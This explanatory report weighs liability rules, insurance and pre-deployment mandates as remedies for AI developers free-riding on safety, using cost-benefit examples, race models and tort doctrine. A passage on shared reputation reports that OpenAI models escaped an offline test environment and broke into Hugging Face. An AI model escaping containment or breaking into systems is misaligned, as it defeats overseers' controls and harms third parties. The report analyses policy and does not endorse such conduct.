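# Liability rules and pre-deployment mandates as remedies for free-riding on AI safety

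## What free-riding on AI safety means, and the remedies proposed

Free-riding on AI safety means benefiting from other developers' spending on AI safety without sharing the cost. That spending pays for safeguards, which are any costly measures that lower the chance or the size of harm from an AI model. For example, developers test models before release, build filters that block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and guard against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In this report, a leader is a company that develops and pays for safeguards first, and a follower is a company that releases comparable models later, with or without safeguards.

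Legal scholars and some AI companies have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. Liability rules make a developer pay for harm its model has caused, while mandates require it to take safety steps before release, whether or not anyone is ever harmed. The choice between them depends partly on what the free-rider has done, because people use "free-riding" for three kinds of conduct with different victims.

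### Three kinds of free-riding

A follower can use safety research that a leader paid for. Suppose a leader spends a year working out how to filter requests about nerve agents and then publishes the method. A rival can build the same filter in a few weeks. Economists call the rival's gain a research spillover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil treats safety research as a public good, because two firms can use the same idea without leaving less for either, and a firm can hardly use an idea without revealing it. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that markets generally supply too little of such goods.

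*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives further reasons to expect a shortfall in safety research. Economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets, and safety research produces mostly intangibles. Exploratory research also has to be funded up front. Some safety work is less affected, since companies have extensively refined established techniques such as training models on people's ratings of their answers. But Trout, whose firm sells AI insurance, notes that several branches of the field are only a few years old and may need breakthroughs. Trout infers the shortfall from the nature of the research and does not measure how much any company held back. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, which is consistent with a shortfall but does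 not show whether spillovers caused it.

Once safety research exists, copying it benefits everyone outside the industry, because the follower's model becomes safer and the leader's is no less safe. Some leaders hope to be copied. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt published safety techniques. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the leader benefits too, because many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and rivals then take an interest in those practices. If so, the private return on safety research is above zero but still smaller than the benefit to society, so a company has less reason to do the work than if it kept the full benefit. Banning the copying would restore that reason but leave more models unprotected, so Weil looks instead to prizes, public subsidies and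 philanthropy.

A follower that releases a model without a safeguard such as a misuse filter saves the cost of the filter, but the people who bear the added risk may never have used the model or heard of the company. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. In Weil's account, developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable AI, while third parties, who have no say, carry most of the risk. "Free-riding" is a slightly loose name for this, since a developer with no rivals would impose the same risk by skipping the filter.

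Competition makes it more tempting to skip safety work. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a company that moves computing power and capital from capabilities to safety risks losing ground to one that does not, so each cuts corners even if all would prefer to slow down. This pressure affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Trout observes that a company that stopped its models from making up facts would win customers, which gives it a strong reason to try. Companies neglect work to prevent rare catastrophes because it brings no reliable commercial advantage.

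Research spillovers and skipped safeguards are separate market failures, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. If courts make followers pay for the harm their models do, followers gain a reason to install the leader's filter, but the leader still earns nothing from the harm its filter prevents at other companies. The same is true of a law that requires filters. Weil thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance but concludes that it cannot solve the public-good problem alone. Copying can even reduce the harm from skipped safeguards, because a follower that installs the leader's published filter stops exposing the public to the risk the filter removes.

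A follower can also rely on the industry's shared reputation. Trout argues that customers know an industry's reputation better than the quality of each product, so a careless firm benefits from trust that careful firms have earned, and its accident harms them all. The model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Public and regulatory backlash reduced profits across the American nuclear industry, whose members came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". After the accident, the operators set up an institute that inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure, backed by the government's power to revoke licences. When the damaged plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damning information about both began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

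Trout wrote before AI had produced any comparable accident. A much smaller test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an offline environment during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that within days many of the biggest technology companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Although OpenAI's models were closed, companies with no part in the accident evidently feared that it would lead to restrictions on them. They were also worried because the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, later urged every company at the frontier to act as if the incident had happened to it.

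Damage to a shared reputation hurts other developers first. They can foresee it and have their own reasons to police one another, whereas members of the public exposed to a follower's unfiltered model cannot police developers.

### Do followers skip safeguards?

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The table gives the overall results on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0, along with the grades in two of the six areas. A safety framework is a company's written plan for judging when a model has become dangerous and what to do then.

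| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

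Three companies are well ahead of the other six on safety. Of those six, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, which urges Mistral to publish a full one. xAI has a framework, but no procedure links a breach of its danger thresholds to the decision to release a model.

On current harms, however, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank above Meta, even though Meta has a framework and they do not. The institute also says Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than the institute had expected. Whether a company has a framework is thus an imperfect guide to how safe its models are. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The experts also chose their own weights and saw no evidence from after June 3, so their grades do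 not reflect the Hugging Face break-in. The grades also cannot show why a company lacks a framework. It may be saving money at the public's expense, it may answer to a different government, or its managers may sincerely think the danger is exaggerated, as Mistral's leadership appears to.

Tests of the models themselves provide more direct evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes wide differences in how well four frontier models' safeguards held up against misuse under identical conditions. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a tracker found large gaps in December in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. These results show that safeguards differ, but they do not measure the resulting harm. Part of the gap for open-weight models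 may also come from how they are released, rather than from developers spending less on safety, because users who have the weights can sometimes remove the protections.

### How leaders respond

If Friedman's account of the race is right, we should expect leaders to loosen their own safeguards, or at least their promises, when followers fail to match them. Anthropic is the best-documented case. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates the steps the company plans to take whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry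 but will not promise to follow alone.

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. An appendix lists the remaining promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation a free-riding follower creates. In other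 cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Other leading developers have kept similar flexibility. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. The Future of Life Institute reports that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, with some making their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

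It is harder to say how far followers caused the retreat, because a company that wanted to loosen its promises anyway could use its competitors as an excuse. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, government action had been slow, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for free-riders more than reacting to them.

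However, there is also evidence that competition leaves a leader some freedom to hold back. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei called for legal guardrails and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It is unclear whether a leader would use that freedom if a careless rival were about to overtake it, since neither of the policy's promises to delay would then apply.

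### Liability, insurance and mandates

Tort law lets someone who suffers harm sue whoever caused it for compensation, even if the two have no contract or earlier dealings. If a delivery van knocks down a garden fence, for example, the householder can claim the cost of repair from the driver, even though they are strangers. Tort law is therefore a natural remedy to consider when an AI model harms people who have no dealings with its developer, and the prospect of paying compensation is supposed to make developers careful beforehand.

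Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A supermarket that leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon will probably have to pay a customer who slips on it, but probably not if its staff put out a warning sign and mopped at once. Someone harmed by an AI model would have to show that a reasonable developer would have used the safeguard that the follower left out.

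Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. In many American states, for example, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had done nothing wrong. A developer under strict liability would likewise pay for the harm its model caused, however thoroughly it had tested the model.

Mandatory insurance would require a firm to have cover for the harm it might have to pay for before it could deploy a model. Most places similarly require drivers to carry liability insurance, so that an injured pedestrian gets compensation even if the driver has no savings. The drawback of insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Trout's case for insurance depends on the claim that insurers can more than make up for this by supervising the firms they cover.

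For AI, a mandate is a legal duty to take stated safety steps before deploying a model. Similarly, a city can keep a restaurant closed until its kitchen passes inspection, even if no diner has fallen ill. Perrigo reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei called for government testing of every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before its release.

### Four tests for a remedy

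A remedy should above all achieve internalization, which means making the follower bear the cost of the risk it creates so that it considers that risk in its decisions. A follower that cares only about money will buy a safeguard when the safeguard costs less than the payments or penalties it expects to avoid.

A firm's ability to pay limits what liability can do, because a court cannot collect money the firm does not have. A firm with too few assets to cover the damages it owes is "judgment-proof". Friedman explains that such a firm has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it can pay, because its victims will bear them.

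Any remedy is also open to capture, meaning that an industry could bend the rule, or the body that enforces it, to its own interest. Leading developers might press for a mandate that suits their products and shuts out new competitors. Developers of every kind might lobby for a liability shield, a law that removes or caps the damages they owe.

The remaining test is speed, meaning how soon the follower changes its behaviour after a new danger appears. Friedman argues that conventional regulation moves far more slowly than AI, so a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. A lawsuit can't begin until an injury occurs, and the judgment may come years later, but a developer that expects to be sued can start taking care at once.

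## When a follower bears the risk it creates

How much care a developer takes before anyone sues depends on the damages it expects to pay. Suppose a follower is about to release a model that could cause an accident doing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. Without safeguards, the chance of the accident is 4%, so the expected harm is $400 million. Safeguards that cost $200 million would lower the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $100 million. They are worth having because they prevent $300 million of expected harm, which is more than they cost.

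In the basic theory, strict liability would make the follower install the safeguards. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of tort law, assumes that society aims to minimize the sum of spending on care and expected harm. A firm under strict liability pays both, so the cheapest choice for the firm is also the cheapest for society. In the example, the follower expects to pay $400 million without safeguards and $300 million with them ($200 million for the safeguards and $100 million for the remaining risk).

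The basic theory assumes that the follower always pays in full and at once, and that carelessness brings it nothing beyond the money it saves on care. Without those assumptions, a follower that cares only about money installs the safeguards if

**q × d × Δp × min(A, H) ≥ c + g**

The left side is the expected liability the follower avoids by installing the safeguards, and the right side is what it gives up to install them.

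| Term | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of the safeguards | $200 million |
| Δp | Fall in the chance of an accident | 3 percentage points |
| H | Harm the accident would do | $10 billion |
| A | The follower's assets; min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H, which is the most a court can collect | Over $10 billion |
| q | Chance that the follower has to pay if the accident happens | 1 |
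| d | Value today of a dollar that the follower pays when judgment comes | 1 |
| g | Extra profit from releasing sooner, without the safeguards | 0 |

With the starting values, the left side is $300 million and the right side is $200 million, so the follower installs the safeguards. The $100 million margin could easily disappear if those values changed.

### Payments that come late or never

If the follower has only an even chance of having to pay (q = 0.5), the expected liability it avoids by adding safeguards falls to $150 million, and it skips them. It adds them only if it thinks the chance is at least two in three. One reason q can be low is that suing costs money. In Shavell's model, a victim sues only when the loss is larger than the victim's legal costs. An accident that took $200 from each of 50 million people would do $10 billion of harm, yet hardly any of them would sue unless they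 could sue together. Courts could offset an even chance of escaping liability by doubling the damages, but they would have to know the odds, and the follower would have to be able to pay $20 billion.

Delay has a similar effect. If judgment is five years away, a company that discounts the future at 20% a year treats the $300 million as worth about $121 million now. At that rate, any wait much longer than two years is enough to make the follower skip the safeguards. At 5% a year, the five-year wait would leave about $235 million, and the follower would still install the safeguards. The 20% rate fits a startup whose investors want fast growth better than it fits an established company with steady profits.

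The effects of these weaknesses multiply. If a follower has an even chance of escaping liability and discounts a judgment five years away at 20% a year, it counts only about $60 million of the original $300 million. A follower with just $2 billion in assets would also count only $60 million, even if it were certain to face judgment at once.

### The gain from releasing sooner

Suppose next that courts work perfectly, but the safeguards take several weeks to build and test. A follower that skips them can sign up customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. If those customers bring in $150 million of profit, skipping the safeguards is worth $350 million to the follower, so full liability of $300 million doesn't deter it.

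The rival is in the same position. The table shows what the follower loses in each case if both companies face full strict liability and a company that skips safeguards alone takes $150 million of profit from the other. It leaves out the $100 million of expected liability that remains even with safeguards, since the follower bears that in every case.

| | Rival installs safeguards | Rival skips them |
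|---|---|---|
| **Follower installs safeguards** | $200 million | $350 million |
| **Follower skips them** | $150 million | $300 million |

The follower is $50 million better off skipping the safeguards whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and lose $300 million each, although each would lose only $200 million if both installed them. The prisoner's dilemma Friedman describes can therefore persist even under perfect liability.

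The $150 million counts as a failure of liability only because it is a transfer from the rival to the follower. If the early release instead created $150 million of new value, say by helping patients who could not wait, skipping the safeguards would be better for society too. Real releases probably do some of both. A court could offset a pure transfer by awarding about $11.7 billion for $10 billion of harm, but it would have to work out how much of the follower's profit came at its rivals' expense. Weil acknowledges that winner-take-all races may distort markets in ways not fully explained by harm to outsiders or underfunded research.

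People inside the leading AI companies describe g as large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, so a company can decide to forgo g. None of these statements quantifies g, and companies that want a common rule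 have some reason to stress the pressure they are under.

An enforced mandate that covers every firm removes g. If a regulator can block any model that lacks the safeguards, skipping them no longer gets a follower to market sooner. Each company then pays the $200 million and keeps its customers. Anthropic has described its own incentives similarly. According to the law and national security publication Lawfare, the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, though this prediction has not been tested.

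Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. In its example, travel agencies use chatbots that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes damage the agency's reputation, which adds to the cost of each sale. An agency that trains its chatbot better has lower costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. For harms like these, g is negative. But that spending may still be too little to protect the public, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. The victims of the $10 billion accident are not customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

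The theory is less settled for harm to outsiders. Trout notes that competition does not lower care in the simplest models once firms are fully liable, but it can in more realistic ones, for example when a firm expects a better return from other research than from safety research. Trout also cites the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that a firm takes less care than its assets alone would predict if it is more likely to fail from poor profits than from a lawsuit. Many AI startups run at large losses and must keep growing to keep their investors, so for them g may include the company's survival.

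### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies an extreme form of this race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. V is the value of the prize, and I is what it costs to deploy. With probability π the AGI is aligned, which means that it does what its makers intend. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever caused it. S is the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are:

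- for the player who deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player who comes second, SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so D does not affect whether a player does better by going first or coming second. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π).

As a hypothetical example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs $10 billion, the chance of alignment is 90%, and a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion. With a $15 billion prize, deploying first is worth −$6.5 billion, which is $13.5 billion in expected winnings minus $10 billion in expected damage and the $10 billion deployment cost. A player with no rival would stay out. But coming second is worth −$10 billion, because the player wins no prize and the rival's AGI exposes it to the same risk of catastrophe. Both players therefore rush to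 deploy, even though each expects to lose money. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from about $11 billion to about $22 billion, and a worse catastrophe would widen it.

Tan's first remedy is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, so that it no longer cancels out. Tan calculates that when the winner takes everything, this liability must reach 2D, or $200 billion with these figures. A player would then deploy only if the prize was worth at least $33 billion, the point at which deployment benefits the two players combined.

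"Double liability", or 2D, is the total damage in a race between two players, including the damage to the one who pays, so it is not a punishment on top of compensation. With ten players, the total would be 10D. Paying for all the harm was not enough for the follower with $150 million to gain. It is enough in Tan's model because Tan counts the whole prize as a benefit to society. If the rival would have delivered much the same benefit a month later, most of the prize is a transfer, and even 2D is too little.

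The cancellation also depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy anyway, with the same risk, so that waiting protects nobody. Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice that players face before the race begins. They find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. So the size of the catastrophe can matter a great deal while players can still influence one another, and Tan's result applies best once they have given up on doing so.

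In practice, it is also hard to see what authority could collect from Tan's players, who are sovereign, as in a race between the United States and China. Weil regards liability as a weak tool against governments in any case, since officials respond more to political than to economic incentives. Tan concedes that nobody could post 2D as security against global ruin and sees more use for the rule in disasters that people would survive. Smaller liabilities also help. With a $15 billion prize, just over $35 billion would be enough to make the players wait.

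Tan's other remedy is an agreement to share the prize. In the example, promising a third of it to whoever comes second would delay deployment as much as $200 billion of liability would.

Tan is inconsistent about when the deploying player pays. In the equations, it pays only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. In the text, it forfeits a deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The second rule is much closer to a mandate, and it needs far less money, because a certain loss of $20 billion deters a player as much as a 10% chance of losing $200 billion.

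### The matching condition for a mandate

The same logic applies to a follower that is thinking of breaking a mandate. If the regulator doesn't approve each release but looks for violations afterwards, g is still there to tempt the follower, which obeys if

**chance of detection × penalty ≥ c + g**

If the follower gains $150 million from an early release, the right side is $350 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, because even if the regulator caught every violation, the follower would be $349 million better off paying the fine than complying. If the penalty is instead the loss of a release worth $1 billion, a 35% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

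This condition does not depend on the chance of an accident. Under liability, the safeguards spare the follower a $10 billion judgment in only three cases out of a hundred, so the judgment has to be enormous to have much effect. A regulator can penalise missing safeguards in every case it detects, so a penalty the follower can pay is enough.

But the condition also leaves out the harm, so a follower has as much reason to obey a bad rule as a good one. Suppose the law required a $200 million measure that lowered the chance of the accident by only one percentage point. The measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm, leaving society $100 million worse off, but a large enough penalty would still make the follower comply. Under strict liability, the follower would sensibly refuse to buy it.

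### Four reasons to prefer one remedy

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the parties can pay for the harm they do, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Most of these correspond to terms in the inequality.

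Strict liability and mandates require different knowledge of c, Δp and H. Under strict liability, a court must establish that the model caused the harm and the size of that harm, but it can leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. A regulator writing a mandate must judge in advance which safeguards are worth their cost. If developers know more than regulators about their own models, this favours liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues nearly the opposite, that under a liability-first system judges and juries without special expertise would probably write the first real standards for AI. This objection applies more strongly to negligence, where the court must decide what reasonable care was, than to strict liability. Developers' knowledge advantage may also be smaller in AI than in other industries, since Anthropic's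 own danger tests were often inconclusive.

The case for liability is weaker when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes (A is smaller than H) or might escape a lawsuit (q is below 1). Weil gives examples in which q would be close to zero. If someone uses AI to spread misinformation or interfere with an election, probably no one will have grounds to sue the developer. Or a developer might publish details of its model that help lagging companies catch up, which frightens the leaders into taking less care. No court could reasonably trace a later accident back to that publication. A regulator does not need to find a victim or prove a chain of causes, so a mandate could cover some of these cases, for instance by restricting what developers publish. A mandate has no such advantage when a follower moves abroad. Weil points out that developers can leave a country to avoid strict liability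 rules, just as they can to avoid other strict rules, and that victims may then struggle to enforce a judgment if the developer has few assets where they live.

Administrative cost is missing from the inequality because much of it falls on victims and the public, but it can still determine whether liability is worth using. In the 2005 survey, Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. If that were true of the $10 billion accident, which has a 1% chance of happening even with safeguards, the expected cost of litigation would be $100 million, equal to the entire net benefit of the safeguards. The true figure would probably be much lower. About half of American tort cases concern car accidents, where the sums are small, and a lawsuit over $10 billion would hardly cost another $10 billion to run. At ten cents per dollar received,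 the expected cost would be $10 million. Liability also costs little when nothing goes wrong, while a regulator has to examine every release, including the great majority that would never have hurt anyone.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort and that the state should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. A catastrophic AI accident looks more like an environmental hazard in that the responsible party may be unable to pay for the harm or may escape suit, though perhaps not in whether regulators know more about the risk than the party creating it. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), found that using both together is generally better than relying on either alone.

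### What neither remedy pays for

Even if liability or a mandate gets every follower to install the safeguards, someone has to invent them first. Suppose ten developers install them, and each installation leaves society $100 million better off. The invention is then worth $1 billion to society, but a leader that is one of the ten gains only $100 million, through its own lower liability. If the research cost $400 million, it would be well worth doing for society but a bad investment for the leader. Neither liability nor a mandate makes followers pay for the research.

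Strict liability does at least make the invention valuable to the other nine, who might each pay up to $100 million for it. The leader could recover its costs by selling it to them if it could stop them from using it for free, which is difficult with an idea. Even a company that can charge for access may not earn enough. In Tsoy's model, the provider of the language model negotiates a fee with every firm that uses it, but may still spend too little on safety because the fees do not fully compensate it for the benefits.

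Because liability cannot close this gap, Weil suggests prizes or subsidies, which would have to make up the difference. In the example, a prize of $300 million would be enough, since together with the $100 million the leader saves on its own model, it would cover the cost of the research.

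## Negligence and strict liability

The worked example has so far assumed strict liability. In the United States, a developer whose model injures someone is more likely to face a negligence claim. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

### What a plaintiff must prove

Duty is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that under American law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers endangered when a follower skips a safeguard.

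To prove breach, the plaintiff must show that the developer took less than reasonable care. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if he omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the worked example, the safeguards cost $200 million and prevent $300 million of expected harm, so a follower that leaves them out is in breach. Juries seldom have such precise figures and mostly decide what a reasonable company would have done.

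To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the safeguards would have prevented the accident, and that the follower's failure to install them led to it in a foreseeable and not too remote way. In the example, the safeguards lower the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, so they would prevent about three in four of the accidents that happen without them. That would often be enough, because a civil plaintiff only needs to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

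Damage generally means injury to people or property. Courts are much less willing to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as the sales a shop loses while a hacked payment network is down.

### The leader's safeguards as a yardstick

A leader's safeguards can help a plaintiff prove that a follower was careless. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If the leading developers all filter requests about nerve agents, a follower with no filter would struggle to persuade a jury that filtering was impossible or too expensive. The leader also benefits, because its rivals must either match its spending or risk paying damages.

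But a follower might reply that most of the industry does no better. Only three of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index were well ahead of the rest on safety, so a jury might conclude that the custom is to do little. The classic answer is *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand nevertheless held the owner liable in 1932, because a receiver cost little and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Under this reasoning, even one leader's filter could count against a follower if the filter was available, affordable and effective.

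The radio in *T.J. Hooper* was already on sale, however, so the case gives a developer a reason to adopt a precaution that others have neglected, but little reason to invent one. Suppose that the follower has installed the $200 million of safeguards and that $20 million of research would halve the remaining 1% chance of an accident. Under strict liability, the research would save the follower $50 million in expected damages, more than it cost. Under negligence, it would save nothing, because a careful follower already owes no damages. A plaintiff could hardly prove that a reasonable company would have made an invention that nobody had made, or that the invention would have prevented the accident. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, similarly concludes that negligence would only require developers to use well-established safety practices.

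A follower can therefore wait for leaders to show what reasonable care looks like. Until they do, a plaintiff has to rely on expert witnesses, many of whom have close professional and social ties to the companies. The standard of care can also fall. By making their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do, leading developers may have made it harder for a future plaintiff to argue that reasonable developers pause.

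Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability might discourage a company from investigating or recording its model's risks, because a plaintiff could use the records to show that the company knew of them. They suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks.

### Two routes to strict liability

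Strict liability could apply through the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, whether the activity is common, and whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. Building models that can carry out cyberattacks, which only a few companies do, might qualify. But courts rarely add to the list of such activities. They also typically don't apply the rule to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it or otherwise given up control, so the rule suits a model still inside a laboratory better than one whose weights anyone can download.

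Campaigners want legislatures to remove doubt about whether frontier AI meets the conditions for strict liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) declares that it does, because frontier AI carries a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate, and a small number of companies profit from it. Developers would then be liable for catastrophic harm even if they had followed industry practice.

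The other route is product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. It is strictest when a manufacturing error affects an individual item, such as a bottle that explodes because of a crack in the glass. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so a plaintiff would usually have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective. In many American states, proving a design defect requires showing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proof of a defect a significant hurdle, and its strict liability bill does not require it.

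American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts most often said it was not, unless it was part of a physical object. Some courts have since been more willing to treat software as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

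### The worked example under each rule

The table shows what a follower that can pay all its damages expects to spend under each rule.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | $400 million in damages | $400 million in damages |
| With safeguards | $200 million for safeguards and $100 million in damages | $200 million for safeguards |
| Damages avoided by installing safeguards | $300 million | $400 million |

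Negligence gives the follower a stronger reason to install the safeguards because a careful company owes nothing, even for accidents that its safeguards fail to prevent. The extra $100 million of incentive could matter in a race. The follower that stood to gain $150 million from an early release would lose $350 million by installing the safeguards. Negligence would still deter it from skipping them, although strict liability did not.

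This result assumes that courts recognise every careless company, excuse every careful one, and set the standard of care at the safeguards that are worth their cost. If courts always excused careful companies but recognised carelessness only 80% of the time, the safeguards would save $320 million, no longer enough to stop the follower in the race from skipping them. If courts guessed, holding half of the careful and half of the careless companies liable, the safeguards would save $150 million, and even a follower outside the race would skip them.

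Courts must also leave profit taken from a rival out of the cost of the safeguards. If the $150 million profit from an early release merely comes from a rival, society loses nothing when the follower waits. A court that counted it anyway would compare $350 million with $300 million of expected harm and wrongly decide that omitting the safeguards was reasonable.

The $400 million also assumes that a careless follower pays for all its accidents, including the one in four that would have happened even with the safeguards. If technical evidence let courts identify and exclude those accidents, the follower's expected damages would fall to $300 million, and the safeguards would save it the same amount under negligence as under strict liability.

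Strict liability has the separate advantage of affecting whether a company releases a model and how widely. Suppose the model would earn $250 million before the cost of safeguards and damages. A careful company facing negligence would release it and make $50 million after paying for safeguards, leaving outsiders to bear $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm too, so it would expect to lose $50 million and would not release the model. The same reasoning applies to each additional use. A company that lets its agents operate a million more bank accounts may add risk even if it protects every account carefully, and a court deciding a negligence claim would rarely ask whether the company should have served fewer customers.

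Withholding the model is the right outcome if the $250 million is the whole benefit. But if the model would also create $100 million of benefits that the company cannot charge for, such as medical discoveries that others can build on, releasing it would leave society $50 million better off, and strict liability would prevent the release. Much of the disagreement over liability for AI is about how often this would happen.

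### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law should fill the gap until the United States properly regulates frontier AI, and should support regulation afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied that liability should be the main policy, with other policies built around it.

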